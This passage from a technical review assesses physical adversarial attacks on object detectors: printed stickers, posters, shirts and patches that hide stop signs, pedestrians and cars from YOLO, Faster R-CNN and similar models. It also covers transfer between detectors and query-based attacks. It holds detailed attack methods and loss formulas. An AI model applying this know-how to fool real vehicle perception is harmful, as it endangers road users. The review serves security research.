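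Finally, Jia and colleagues drove an unnamed 2021 car past the altered signs. The car normally displayed the speed limit after passing a sign, but it did not display the 40 limit after passing the sign altered to escape detection or the one altered to get any wrong label. These were transfer attacks, because the group knew nothing about the car's detector. They described the work as the first physical attack on a production-grade object detector in a real vehicle. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, but Jia and colleagues class that system as an image classifier. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports that Jia's group tried each attack on the car only once, and that a rebuilt version of the attack had no effect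 on any of four newer cars.

Bright light limits an attack even more when the attacker projects the pattern onto the sign. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) hid a stop sign from YOLO v3 in over 99% of frames in a dim hall, at distances of 1 to 12 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees to either side. The success rate dropped as they made the hall brighter.

### Which comparisons are sound

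The table lists the main white-box tests of printed disappearance attacks. The last column gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign or, for Jia and colleagues, no speed-limit sign.

| Attack | Detector | Print | Distance | Angle | Light | Clean control | Sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | Poster; stickers | Up to 9 m | Head-on | Indoors and outdoors | None in the results | 85–86% indoors, 63–73% outdoors |
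| Chen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Poster with plain lettering | Up to 12 m indoors; from about 60 m by car | Up to 60° indoors, at 1.5 m only | Indoors; daylight in varied weather | Real sign beside the print on the drive | Over 99% on the drive |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v3 | Stickers | 1–25 m | Up to 60° | Indoors, sun, cloud | Plain sign at matching distances and angles | 92% indoors, 60% outdoors (head-on) |
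| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 1–25 m | Head-on | Indoors and outdoors | None in the results | 75% indoors, 67% outdoors |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | Poster (complete sign) | Up to 30 m | Up to 60° | Sun, cloud, night | Scores for a plain sign, but no rate for the drive | 96% on the drive |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the attacks, because each study used different detectors and thresholds, and a poster has at least four times the area of stickers that cover a quarter of the sign.

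The published comparisons of range are also misleading. Zhao and colleagues claimed to have increased the attack distance by 52% and the angle by 75%. They compared their 25 metres and 60 degrees with 12 metres and 15 degrees for ShapeShifter, but divided each difference by their own figure rather than ShapeShifter's. Nor were 12 metres and 15 degrees ShapeShifter's limits. Chen and colleagues took no indoor photos of it beyond 12 metres, and at 3 metres it worked at 30 degrees, the widest angle they tried there. Jia and colleagues also list 12 metres for ShapeShifter. Both groups left out ShapeShifter's drive-by test, which started about 60 metres away and had a clean control in every frame. On that evidence, ShapeShifter, the oldest of the three attacks, had the longest range, although its 4K video gave the detector far more detail of distant signs than a low-resolution camera would.

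Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Researchers kept the detector the same when they tested the benefit of realistic backgrounds, the effect of a pole, and the difference between the print and the real sign beside it. Together, the studies also support the conclusion that printed patterns can hide signs from several types of detector.

### Rebuilding the attacks

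None of the groups behind the attacks on YOLO v2, v3 and v5 had released their code. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) consulted the original researchers and rebuilt all three attacks. It first tested each attack on the same detector and over the same distances as in the original paper.

| Attack | Reported by the original paper | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
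| RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues) | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.7% |

These results are good evidence that the attacks work in a white-box setting, since another team got at least similar rates with its own prints. They also show that a gap between the rates in two papers can be a poor guide to which attack is better. RP2 was slightly better than Zhao and colleagues' attack by the original figures but far worse by the new ones. The rebuilt version of Zhao and colleagues' attack did 24 points better than the original, which the team attributed to differences such as the search settings and the photographs used.

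The team then printed stop-sign patterns from all three attacks and tested them outdoors over the same 30 metres, again each against the detector it was made for. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Distance | RP2 on YOLO v2 | Zhao and colleagues on YOLO v3 | Jia and colleagues on YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
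| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

The attack with the highest reported rate now had the lowest average. The change of sign may be partly responsible, because Jia and colleagues had designed their attack for a speed limit sign. RP2's average is less impressive than it looks, because its figures match those Wang and colleagues published in 2023, when YOLO v2 could not detect even a plain stop sign beyond 20 metres. By contrast, in measurements by Zhao and colleagues, YOLO v3 detected a plain sign head-on in every frame up to 20 metres and in 93% of frames from 20 to 25 metres.

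The averages also don't show the distances at which each attack fails. The stickers by Zhao and colleagues hid the sign almost completely beyond 15 metres, the stopping distance at 30 miles per hour, and were least effective at 5 to 10 metres, where it would be too late to brake. The pattern by Jia and colleagues failed at 15 to 20 metres, where the car could still stop, because YOLO v5 detected the sign in 97% of frames.

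## 2018 to 2026: how attacks transfer between detectors

Nearly all the success rates so far come from white-box tests, but someone who wants to fool a car usually has to rely on a transfer attack. Lu, Sibai and Fabry tried this on YOLO in 2017, with uncertain results. Since then, other groups have reported transfer rates from zero to 99%, depending on the pattern and the detector.

### Shared features, different boxes

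*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains transfer through non-robust features, the subtle patterns that Sato and colleagues later suspected in generated images. A small change to an image can disrupt these features. Networks trained on separate samples of the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so the same change can fool more than one network. To test this, the researchers trained several types of network on images in which only non-robust features were useful. The better a type of network learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples from the original model fooled ordinary networks of that type.

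This theory suggests that published tests may overstate the danger to cars. Most of the detectors in the stop-sign experiments were trained on the same public dataset, MS-COCO. A carmaker's detector, trained on its own images, may share fewer weaknesses with a public surrogate.

Models can also share a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tried to separate the effects of backbone, pretraining and training data on transfer. A shared backbone mattered more for one attack, while pretraining and training data mattered more for another, which used EOT. Printed attacks also rely on EOT, but the study trained each model only once and tested models that recognise faked media, so its results are only weak evidence about road signs.

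Large printed patterns may transfer simply because they cover part of the sign, which removes evidence that every detector uses. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of aerial images, therefore compares the effect of its patch on each model with that of a control patch of the same size. Most of the stop-sign studies have no such control. Smoothness may also help patterns transfer. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, cite earlier work in which smooth patterns transferred better than finely detailed ones, which tended to fit the quirks of a single model. If so, the total variation penalty that Eykholt and colleagues added to make their patterns work from farther away may also have helped the patterns transfer.

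The structure of detectors makes attacks harder to transfer. A disappearance attack has to suppress every box that would be labelled as the sign, and the boxes of YOLO v2 differ from the proposals of Faster R-CNN. A pattern that suppresses all the YOLO boxes may still leave Faster R-CNN with one proposal labelled "stop sign", of a size or shape that YOLO has no box for.

Detectors also resize images differently. If one shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 608 and another shrinks it to 1,000, a detail 12 pixels wide becomes about 4 pixels wide for the first detector and 6 for the second. A pattern computed at one resolution may therefore be too fine or too coarse at the other.

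Detectors from the same family are more alike, and a hiding attack transferred better between them in *SwitchPatch* (2025), a study of patches whose effect an attacker can switch. The attack was computed on YOLO v3 and tested in three scenarios. It succeeded 50%, 20% and 50% of the time on YOLO v5, compared with 26%, 9% and 22% on EfficientDet, which is from another family.

DETR and related detectors differ even more. They use a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another, and produce a small set of predictions, at most one per object. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that these detectors have no dense map of object scores and no non-maximum suppression, so attacks designed around those features are much less effective. The paper also cites an analysis in which adversarial images transferred readily between versions of DETR but far less well to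 Faster R-CNN.

### The YOLO v2 patterns on Faster R-CNN

Eykholt and colleagues printed a poster and stickers to fool YOLO v2, then ran the videos of them through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attacks transferred. The table shows the frames in which each detector reported no stop sign.

| Print and setting | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (86%) | 189 of 220 (86%) |
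| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85%) | 146 of 248 (59%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (73%) | 84 of 209 (40%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

Indoors, the poster seems to have transferred perfectly, but the thresholds make the two columns hard to compare. The Faster R-CNN program had a default threshold of 0.8, and the paper mentions no other setting for it. If a plain sign scores 0.95 and the pattern lowers the score to 0.75, the detector discards the box and the frame counts as a success for the attack, even though 0.75 is still a high score for "stop sign". At a threshold of 0.5 or 0.3, the same frame would count as a detection. On YOLO v2, the pattern would have had to bring the score below the stated threshold of 0.1. The two detectors also calculate their scores differently, so even equal thresholds would not make the comparison exactly fair.

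At the high threshold, a small or blurred stop sign that scores 0.75 without any pattern also counts as hidden, and the paper has no control footage of plain signs to show how often this happened. Lowering the threshold can only turn misses into detections, so if the group used the default, its hiding rates for Faster R-CNN are upper limits for these videos at any lower threshold. Outdoors, the stickers would then have hidden the sign in at most 19% of frames.

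The frame totals differ between the detectors, although Eykholt and colleagues say they used the same videos. Leaving out some frames for Faster R-CNN can't be the whole explanation, because its totals for the stickers are higher than YOLO's, by 19 frames outdoors. The discrepancy is too small to change the finding that the stickers transferred poorly outdoors. Their success rate over the other 230 frames would be 12% if the detector missed the sign in all 19 extra frames, and 20% if it missed the sign in none of them.

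### Weak and strong transfer from Faster R-CNN

Chen and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction. They computed each ShapeShifter sign using one version of Faster R-CNN, then ran 15 indoor photos of it through seven other detectors trained on MS-COCO. They counted the attack as failed if the detector reported a stop sign with a score of at least 30%. The table shows in how many of the 15 photos each detector missed the sign.

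| Detector and backbone | "Person" sign | "Sports ball" sign | Untargeted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 (white-box) | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet v2 | 14 | 15 | 3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| SSD, MobileNet v2 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| SSD, Inception v2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

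Chen and colleagues correctly concluded that their patterns failed to transfer to most models, but the "person" sign worked on three of the seven unseen detectors at least nearly as well as on the one it was designed for. Distance and angle can't explain this, because R-FCN and the MobileNet version of SSD found the untargeted sign in all 15 photos. Although Chen and colleagues had not intended that sign as a control, it shows that both detectors could recognise an altered stop sign from every position.

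Neither the type of detector nor the backbone predicts these results well. The "person" sign hardly affected three versions of Faster R-CNN, but hid from SSD, which finds objects in a single stage. It worked far better on the SSD with a MobileNet backbone than on the one with Inception v2, even though the surrogate also used Inception v2. The "person" sign hid in 43% of the transfer tests, and the untargeted sign in only 3%. Chen and colleagues suggested that patterns computed in many small steps tend to transfer poorly, but this can't explain the difference because they computed all three signs that way.

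Zhao and colleagues had much better results with stickers computed on Faster R-CNN. They ran one indoor clip of 701 frames and one outdoor clip of 839 frames through four other detectors at a threshold of 50%.

| Target detector | Sign missed indoors | Sign missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 98.7% | 76.8% |
| SSD | 90.7% | 78% |
| R-FCN | 91% | 72% |
| Mask R-CNN | 85.7% | 58% |

R-FCN and Mask R-CNN are two-stage detectors like Faster R-CNN, so they might be expected to share its weaknesses. The results on YOLO v3 and SSD are more surprising because those are one-stage detectors. In the same group's tests with and without a pole, Faster R-CNN itself missed a printed sign on a pole in only 75% of frames indoors and 67% outdoors. When an attack works better on an unfamiliar detector than on its own, the reason may be that the clip was easier or that the detector also misses plain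 signs. SSD could not find even a plain stop sign beyond 15 metres, so Zhao and colleagues tested it only on footage filmed from within about 12.5 metres, but they published no plain-sign rates for R-FCN or Mask R-CNN.

The choice of surrogate made a large difference. Stickers computed on YOLO v3 hid the sign from most of the other detectors in about half or more of the frames indoors, but in less than 20% outdoors. Outdoors, they hid it from Mask R-CNN in 9% of frames, compared with 58% for stickers computed on Faster R-CNN.

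The creation attack worked better on Mask R-CNN than the YOLO v3 stickers did. Mask R-CNN detected a stop sign on the poster in 56% of outdoor frames. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes real ones harder to hide and fake ones easier to create. SSD detected the poster as a stop sign in only 8% of frames.

Zhao and colleagues list ShapeShifter as unable to transfer, but its "person" sign evaded a version of R-FCN in 11 of 15 indoor photos (73%), while their own stickers evaded R-FCN in 72% of outdoor video frames. The test conditions are too different for a precise comparison, but the gap between the two methods depends heavily on which ShapeShifter sign and target detector are compared.

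### Three attacks on six newer models

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested transfer on a wider range of models. The team rebuilt three disappearance attacks, printed them, and filmed them outdoors. It then tested them on six target models: YOLO v8, the transformer-based YOLOS and DETR, two versions of Faster R-CNN, and Mask R-CNN. The table gives the average share of frames in which the models missed the stop sign.

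| Distance | RP2 | Zhao and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 36.4% | 20.7% | 29.2% |
| 5–10 m | 32.0% | 26.5% | 36.4% |
| 10–15 m | 29.6% | 37.2% | 29.3% |
| 15–20 m | 46.0% | 42.6% | 34.0% |
| 20–25 m | 61.3% | 54.9% | 45.5% |
| 25–30 m | 50.0% | 51.2% | 40.1% |
| Average | 42.6% | 38.9% | 35.7% |

This order of the three attacks is the reverse of the order in the original papers. By the team's account, those papers reported transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for Zhao and colleagues' attack, and 89.8% for Jia and colleagues' attack. When the distances and targets are the same, the three rates are within seven percentage points of each other, so most of the original gap probably came from differences between the tests.

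Some of these misses may have little to do with the patterns. At 15 to 20 metres, the pattern by Jia and colleagues hid the sign from YOLO v5, the model it was designed to fool, in only 3% of frames, but from the six unfamiliar models in 34%. The published averages don't include results for plain signs, so it is unclear how often these models would have missed one at that distance. The miss rates within 10 metres, between 21% and 36%, are probably the best evidence of how well the patterns transferred, because ordinary misses should be rare at that range.

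An average over six models also hides the differences that matter most to an attacker. An average of about 43% could mean that all six models missed the sign in about 43% of frames, or that two always missed it and the other four missed it in 14% of frames. Chen and colleagues' results were uneven, as in the second case, and so were the tests on commercial cars, where most transfer attacks failed and a few succeeded every time.

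### Training on several detectors at once

An attacker can try to avoid the quirks of a single surrogate by computing the pattern on several. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed a patch on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN together. The search minimises a weighted sum of the losses on the two models:

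α₁ · L₁ + α₂ · L₂

L₁ and L₂ are high when the detectors still recognise the objects. At each step of the search, the method updates the weights α₁ and α₂ by subtracting an amount proportional to each model's loss, then rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose both weights are 0.5, the losses are 0.8 and 0.2, and the step size is 0.1. The weights fall to 0.42 and 0.48, which rescale to about 0.47 and 0.53. The search therefore gives less weight to the detector that is harder to fool. Zhu and colleagues wanted to stop one model with a large loss from dominating, but an attacker who has to fool both might prefer to give that model more weight.

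The new weighting made little difference. A stronger attack gives a detector a lower mean average precision, and removing the weighting raised that score by at most 0.4 points on any of the three detectors tested.

The third detector, SSD, is the only one the search did not use, so only its results measure transfer to a new model. On MS-COCO images with the patch pasted over the centre of each object, SSD scored 32.1%. With a plain white patch it scored 52.1%, so covering the objects can't explain the whole effect. An older patch computed on YOLO v5 alone had already reduced SSD's score to 37.5%. The new patch lowered the score by about five points more than the older one, and by only 2.5 points more on a second set of images.

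Zhu and colleagues also tried other combinations of surrogates, which provide two more tests of transfer. The table shows the mean average precision of each detector.

| Patch computed on | YOLO v5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% (unseen) |
| YOLO v5 and SSD | 33.1% | 33.9% (unseen) | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2% (unseen) | 28.3% | 29.0% |
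| All three | 22.9% | 29.4% | 30.7% |

The patch computed on Faster R-CNN and SSD harmed YOLO v5 more than the patch computed on YOLO v5 and SSD did. Faster R-CNN may be a good surrogate, which would also fit the results of Zhao and colleagues. Adding SSD to Faster R-CNN and YOLO v5 improved the attack on SSD by only 1.4 points, whereas the patch computed on YOLO v5 and SSD reduced SSD's score to 21.0%. Including a detector among the surrogates therefore does not guarantee a strong attack on it.

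Patches made to attack image classifiers transfer much less well to detectors. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) applied such patches to Faster R-CNN and four versions of YOLO, and mean average precision fell by only 3 to 4.4 points. With added image noise it fell by 16 to 21 points in total, but the published comparison doesn't include noise alone, so the patch may have contributed little to the larger drop.

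Other attacks still use a single surrogate but try to improve the conditions in which they are carried out. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) hides a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia printed on T-shirts. The researchers chose the flower because its colour and rough shape resemble the stop signs in CARLA, a driving simulator. Several pedestrians wearing the shirts walk together so that the pattern comes into view when it is most likely to work. The flower's resemblance to a stop sign may help the pattern transfer, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the effect comes from the adversarial changes.

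### Querying the target for scores

An attacker who can send images to the target and see its scores doesn't need a surrogate. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) describe one such attack, PatchBandit, in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*. PatchBandit chooses where to put a small patch, tries several random changes to its colours, and sends each version to the detector. It then moves the colours towards the changes that lowered the object's score most. If three changes lower the score by 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, the patch moves towards the first, which beat the average of 0.05, and away from the last, which fell short of it. When the search stalls, PatchBandit enlarges the patch.

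The attack counted as successful only if it lowered the score for the original object by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. In digital images, the attack succeeded in 77.5% of cases on YOLO v5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS. The median patch covered about 8% of the image for YOLO v5 and YOLOS, but less than 1% for Faster R-CNN.

The number of queries the attack needs is less certain. For the same version of PatchBandit on YOLO v5, the median is 1,079 queries in one table and 49 in another. For Faster R-CNN, it is 177 and 8. The larger number is about 22 times the smaller in both cases, so the smaller ones may count rounds of the search, each with about 22 queries. The paper's claim that its attack needs over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier one, which needed about 110,000, is based on the figure of 49. With 1,079, it would need about a hundred times fewer.

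MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed a separate patch for each image, whereas a printed sign has to work in every frame as the car approaches. Their attack also needs the detector's scores, which a car does not normally reveal. An attacker might get them by running a copy of the detector, but having a copy would usually allow a white-box attack as well.

*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses queries to design a 3D pedestrian intended to evade two detectors. One detector uses only camera images, and the other also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An AI agent based on a language model edits text descriptions of the pedestrian's shape and appearance, and a generator turns them into a 3D figure. Software then inserts the figure into the camera images and lidar data of recorded driving scenes. The agent receives only the detectors' final boxes and scores.

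For each detector, the loss at one viewing angle is

max(s − θ, 0)

where s is the pedestrian's score and θ is the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.3, and any score below 0.3 gives no loss. The attack therefore spends no effort on lowering a score that is already too low for detection. This saves queries, but it might also make the figure less likely to transfer to a detector with a lower threshold. Each new figure costs eight queries, because the software shows it to two detectors from four angles.

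### From digital images to printed objects

In a digital transfer test, researchers paste the pattern into an image, so both detectors receive the exact colours the attacker computed. In a printed test, the printer, the light and the camera can alter the pattern before the detectors receive it. Eykholt and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all measured transfer with printed signs. The success rates for the 2026 ensemble and query attacks come from digital images. Zhu and colleagues also printed their patches and published photographs in which detectors miss cars and people, but gave no success rates for these printed tests.

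MohajerAnsari and colleagues photographed one printed patch on bottles in four conditions, from about half a metre away. YOLO v5 labelled the bottle a chair in one photo and a television monitor in another. In the other two, it still detected a bottle, with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place. At most two of the four photos met the paper's own test for success. The team had computed the patch for YOLO v5, so the photos show transfer only to new bottles and viewpoints, not to another detector.

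Printing does not always weaken transfer. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared patches computed and applied digitally with patches computed and applied in the physical world. For one attack on Faster R-CNN, the digital version lowered confidence across different detectors by an average of 39.1%, and the physical version lowered it by 52.4%. A patch computed under real conditions may have to rely on features that both cameras and other detectors pick up, but the two versions differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

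A printed attack that fools one model may fail against another in the same car. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a printed ShapeShifter stop sign by driving a vehicle towards it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the car's segmentation model, which marks the outline of each object, still found it at both distances. The test covered only one sign, but both models received images from the same camera, so differences in printing or lighting can't explain why only the detector was fooled.

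## 2018 to 2026: printed patterns that hide people and vehicles

Every stop sign is a flat, stiff octagon in the same red, so a pattern computed for one sign should fit the others. People differ in build, clothing, skin colour and pose. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, add that people appear in many more settings than stop signs, look different from behind, and have no fixed place to put a pattern. Researchers therefore began to compute a single pattern from photographs of many people or vehicles instead of many views of one sign.

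### A patch that need not touch the object

An attack can avoid the placement problem by leaving the objects alone. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted a small square into the top left corner of digital photos, computed to make the detector treat it as the only object in the image. On photos of 20 kinds of object, the mean average precision of Faster R-CNN fell from 75.1% to 2.9%, and that of YOLO from 65.7% to about 3.4%. These final scores are averages of the paper's results for individual classes; its text gives both as 0.

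Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, point out that this patch could not be printed, because the search never kept its colours within the range an image can hold and a pixel could be brighter than white. They rebuilt the method with that limit and tested it on YOLO v3 at a threshold of 0.5. Mean average precision fell only from 40.9% to 26.8%. Their own patch, under the same limit, reduced it to 7.2%.

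The DPatch search largely meets its goal once the detector reports the patch, even if the detector also reports a dog and a bicycle in the same photo. Lee and Kolter instead maximised the detector's error on the real objects, so their search would continue until the detector no longer reported the dog or the bicycle.

They slightly overstate the result in their summary, which describes a fall from 55.4% to single digits. The 55.4% score was measured at a threshold of 0.001, where the patch reduced it to 13.8%. At matching thresholds, the patch removed 75% to 82% of the score, which is still a very strong digital attack.

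For the physical test, Lee and Kolter held a printed pattern in front of a webcam and ran YOLO v3 on the video. The detector missed objects that the pattern did not touch, including moving ones. The effect was weaker on distant objects, and YOLO v3 still detected the objects with the highest confidence scores. Lee and Kolter report no success rates for the printed pattern.

Lee and Kolter suggested that a sign on the pavement could hide pedestrians, cars and road signs from a self-driving car all at once. That would be worse than one altered stop sign, but their webcam demonstration is weak evidence for it. In the digital tests, the patch was at least a fifth as wide as the image. A roadside sign takes up that much of a car's view only when the car has almost reached it.

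### A board held in front of the body

Thys and colleagues put their pattern on a cardboard square about 40 centimetres wide for a person to hold. They tried three ways to hide people from YOLO v2: lowering the confidence that a box contains an object, the probability that the object is a person, or the product of the two. The table shows how many people the detector still found in digital photos at a threshold of 0.4.

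| Pattern pasted onto each person | People detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Lowers the "person" probability | 78% |
| Lowers the product | 39% |
| Lowers the box confidence | 26% |

The first figure is 100% by definition, because YOLO v2's own detections served as the correct answers. The noise patch, a control for the effect of covering part of the body, hid 13% of people, while the best pattern hid 74%.

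Patterns that attacked the label tended to turn into pictures of other things. One came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. In their stop-sign work, Eykholt and colleagues describe a loss that lowers only the stop-sign probability, so they may have attacked the less vulnerable of the two factors, although a result for people may not hold for signs.

The evidence for the printed board is much weaker. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and judged that it worked well when held in the right position, but did not count the frames in which it worked. They also report that their patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

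### Patterns on cloth

A shirt creases and stretches as its wearer moves, so the pattern has a slightly different shape in every frame. Researchers use EOT to simulate rotations and changes of size for signs, but these transformations keep straight lines straight and cannot imitate a fold. To measure the folds, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, filmed people moving in a shirt with a chequerboard print and recorded how the corners of the squares shifted between frames. They then applied the same distortions to the adversarial pattern during the search, using a thin plate spline, a formula that moves marked points to new positions and smoothly bends the area between them.

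The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the wearer. In the digital tests, software placed the pattern on filmed shirts.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | Detector | Digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With simulated folds | YOLO v2 | 74% | 57% |
| Without simulated folds | YOLO v2 | 48% | 37% |
| Method designed for the cardboard square | YOLO v2 | 24% | 18% |
| With simulated folds | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |
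| Without simulated folds | Faster R-CNN | 34% | 26% |
| Method designed for the cardboard square | Faster R-CNN | 22% | 14% |

Most of the patterns lost about a quarter of their success when printed. Simulating the folds raised success by more than printing lowered it, which is good evidence that bending was a separate problem. The older method's low rates apply only to shirts, since Thys and colleagues designed it for a stiff board.

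In the digital tests, a frame counted as a success only if the detector also found a second person in ordinary clothes. This is a good control, like the real sign that Chen and colleagues placed beside their print. But the detection threshold was 0.7, which is fairly high and favours the attack.

The T-shirt worked best within 4 metres of the camera and within 20 degrees of head-on. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not record the pattern clearly. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 14 metres to brake, or about 23 metres including the driver's reaction time, so these results give little reason to think that the shirt would hide a pedestrian from a car that still had time to stop. A metal sign would not lose effectiveness through folding, as the shirt did.

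Researchers later designed clothing to work from more viewing angles. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) covered whole T-shirts, skirts and dresses with a pattern so that a camera would see part of it from any side. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports a success rate of 86.6% against YOLO v2 in digital tests, and printed rates of up to 100% for people standing still and up to 77% for people moving. The printed figures are the best results rather than averages, so they don't show that printing helped.

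### Why printed patterns lose strength

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, tested posters and sweatshirts and looked for the cause of the gap between digital and printed results. Their loss adds up a penalty for every candidate box:

Σ over boxes i of max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Sᵢ is the box's score on a scale where anything above 0 counts as a detection. A box with a score of 2 contributes 9, a score of 0 contributes 1, and a score of −3 contributes 0, so boxes far below the threshold don't affect the search.

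In digital images, a pattern computed on YOLO v2 cut YOLO v2's average precision for people from 63.6% to 10.7%. It also cut the average precision of a version of Faster R-CNN that was not used to compute it, from 82.2% to 21.5%. A plain grey patch reduced the two scores to 48% and 50%, so simply covering the body accounts for about 30% of the first drop and just over half of the second.

Most of the transfer between detectors disappeared when the patterns were printed. In 630 photos that the group took at 15 locations, with and without posters, the same version of Faster R-CNN did only slightly worse with the posters. Sweatshirts with patterns made for YOLO v2 hid the wearer from that detector about half the time but did not transfer well to others. A poster held upside down worked poorly, which suggests that the attack depended on the specific pattern rather than on bold colours in general.

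To find out why, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls from printed photographs of people, laid small paper patches on them and photographed the result. The dolls had no moving cloth and the prints were accurate, yet the patches worked only slightly better than the full-size posters. The group concluded that most of the loss in effectiveness comes from the imaging process, including the camera's processing, pixelation and compression. This should apply to road signs too, because their images go through similar steps.

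Wu and colleagues also simulated crumpled fabric, but this made their patterns less effective, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it helped. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the simulation making it harder to find a good pattern. The results may also differ because Xu and colleagues copied distortions from a real moving shirt, while Wu and colleagues generated random ones.

### Pedestrian patches in 2026

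In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack three stages of detection together. Their loss lowers the scores of boxes labelled "person", moves those boxes away from the real person, and interferes with the filter that removes duplicates. The paper's text mentions seven detectors, but its results cover eight. The table gives mean average precision on digital photos when the patch was tested on the same detector used to compute it. The score without a patch is 100% by definition.

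| Detector | 2019 method of Thys and colleagues | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| YOLO v3 | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| YOLO v3-tiny | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| YOLO v4 | 19.7% | 18.9% |
| YOLO v5 | 13.4% | 6.2% |
| YOLO v8 | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| YOLO v9 | 15.8% | 7.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.4% | 28.4% |

Newer versions of YOLO are no safer than older ones in this test, and the seven-year-old method still works on all of them. The gain from the new method ranges from less than one point on YOLO v4 to 11 points on Faster R-CNN.

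The paper's claims about transfer are harder to assess because its text and table are inconsistent about which detector is the target. A patch computed on YOLO v2 leaves YOLO v4 with a score of 0.08% according to the table's labels, but 37.16% according to the text.

Volunteers also wore printed patches at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. Yan and colleagues report that the patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and most consistently from the front. They measured success rates for the prints but average precision for the digital images, so the results do not show how much less effective the patches were when printed. The distances are also far too short for a road, since a car at 30 miles per hour covers 1.5 metres in about a tenth of a second.

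### Cars seen from above

The best evidence on printed patterns for vehicles comes from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021). They trained YOLO v3 to find cars in overhead images, then laid printed patterns on car roofs or on the ground around the cars. They filmed a side street from 40 metres up in a building and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table shows how far the patterns lowered the detector's confidence that a car was present.

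| Place and pattern | Random pattern, digital | Adversarial pattern, digital | Adversarial pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The digital and printed columns use slightly different averages, but the pattern around the car clearly lost the most effect when printed. The roof pattern lost almost nothing on the side street, but in the car park its average effect fell to 51%, the same as a random pattern's in the digital test. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern, so part of the effect may come from covering the roof.

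A lower score doesn't always hide a car. If a car normally scores 0.9, a 25% reduction leaves it at about 0.67, still above a detection threshold of 0.5, while a 79% reduction lowers it to 0.19.

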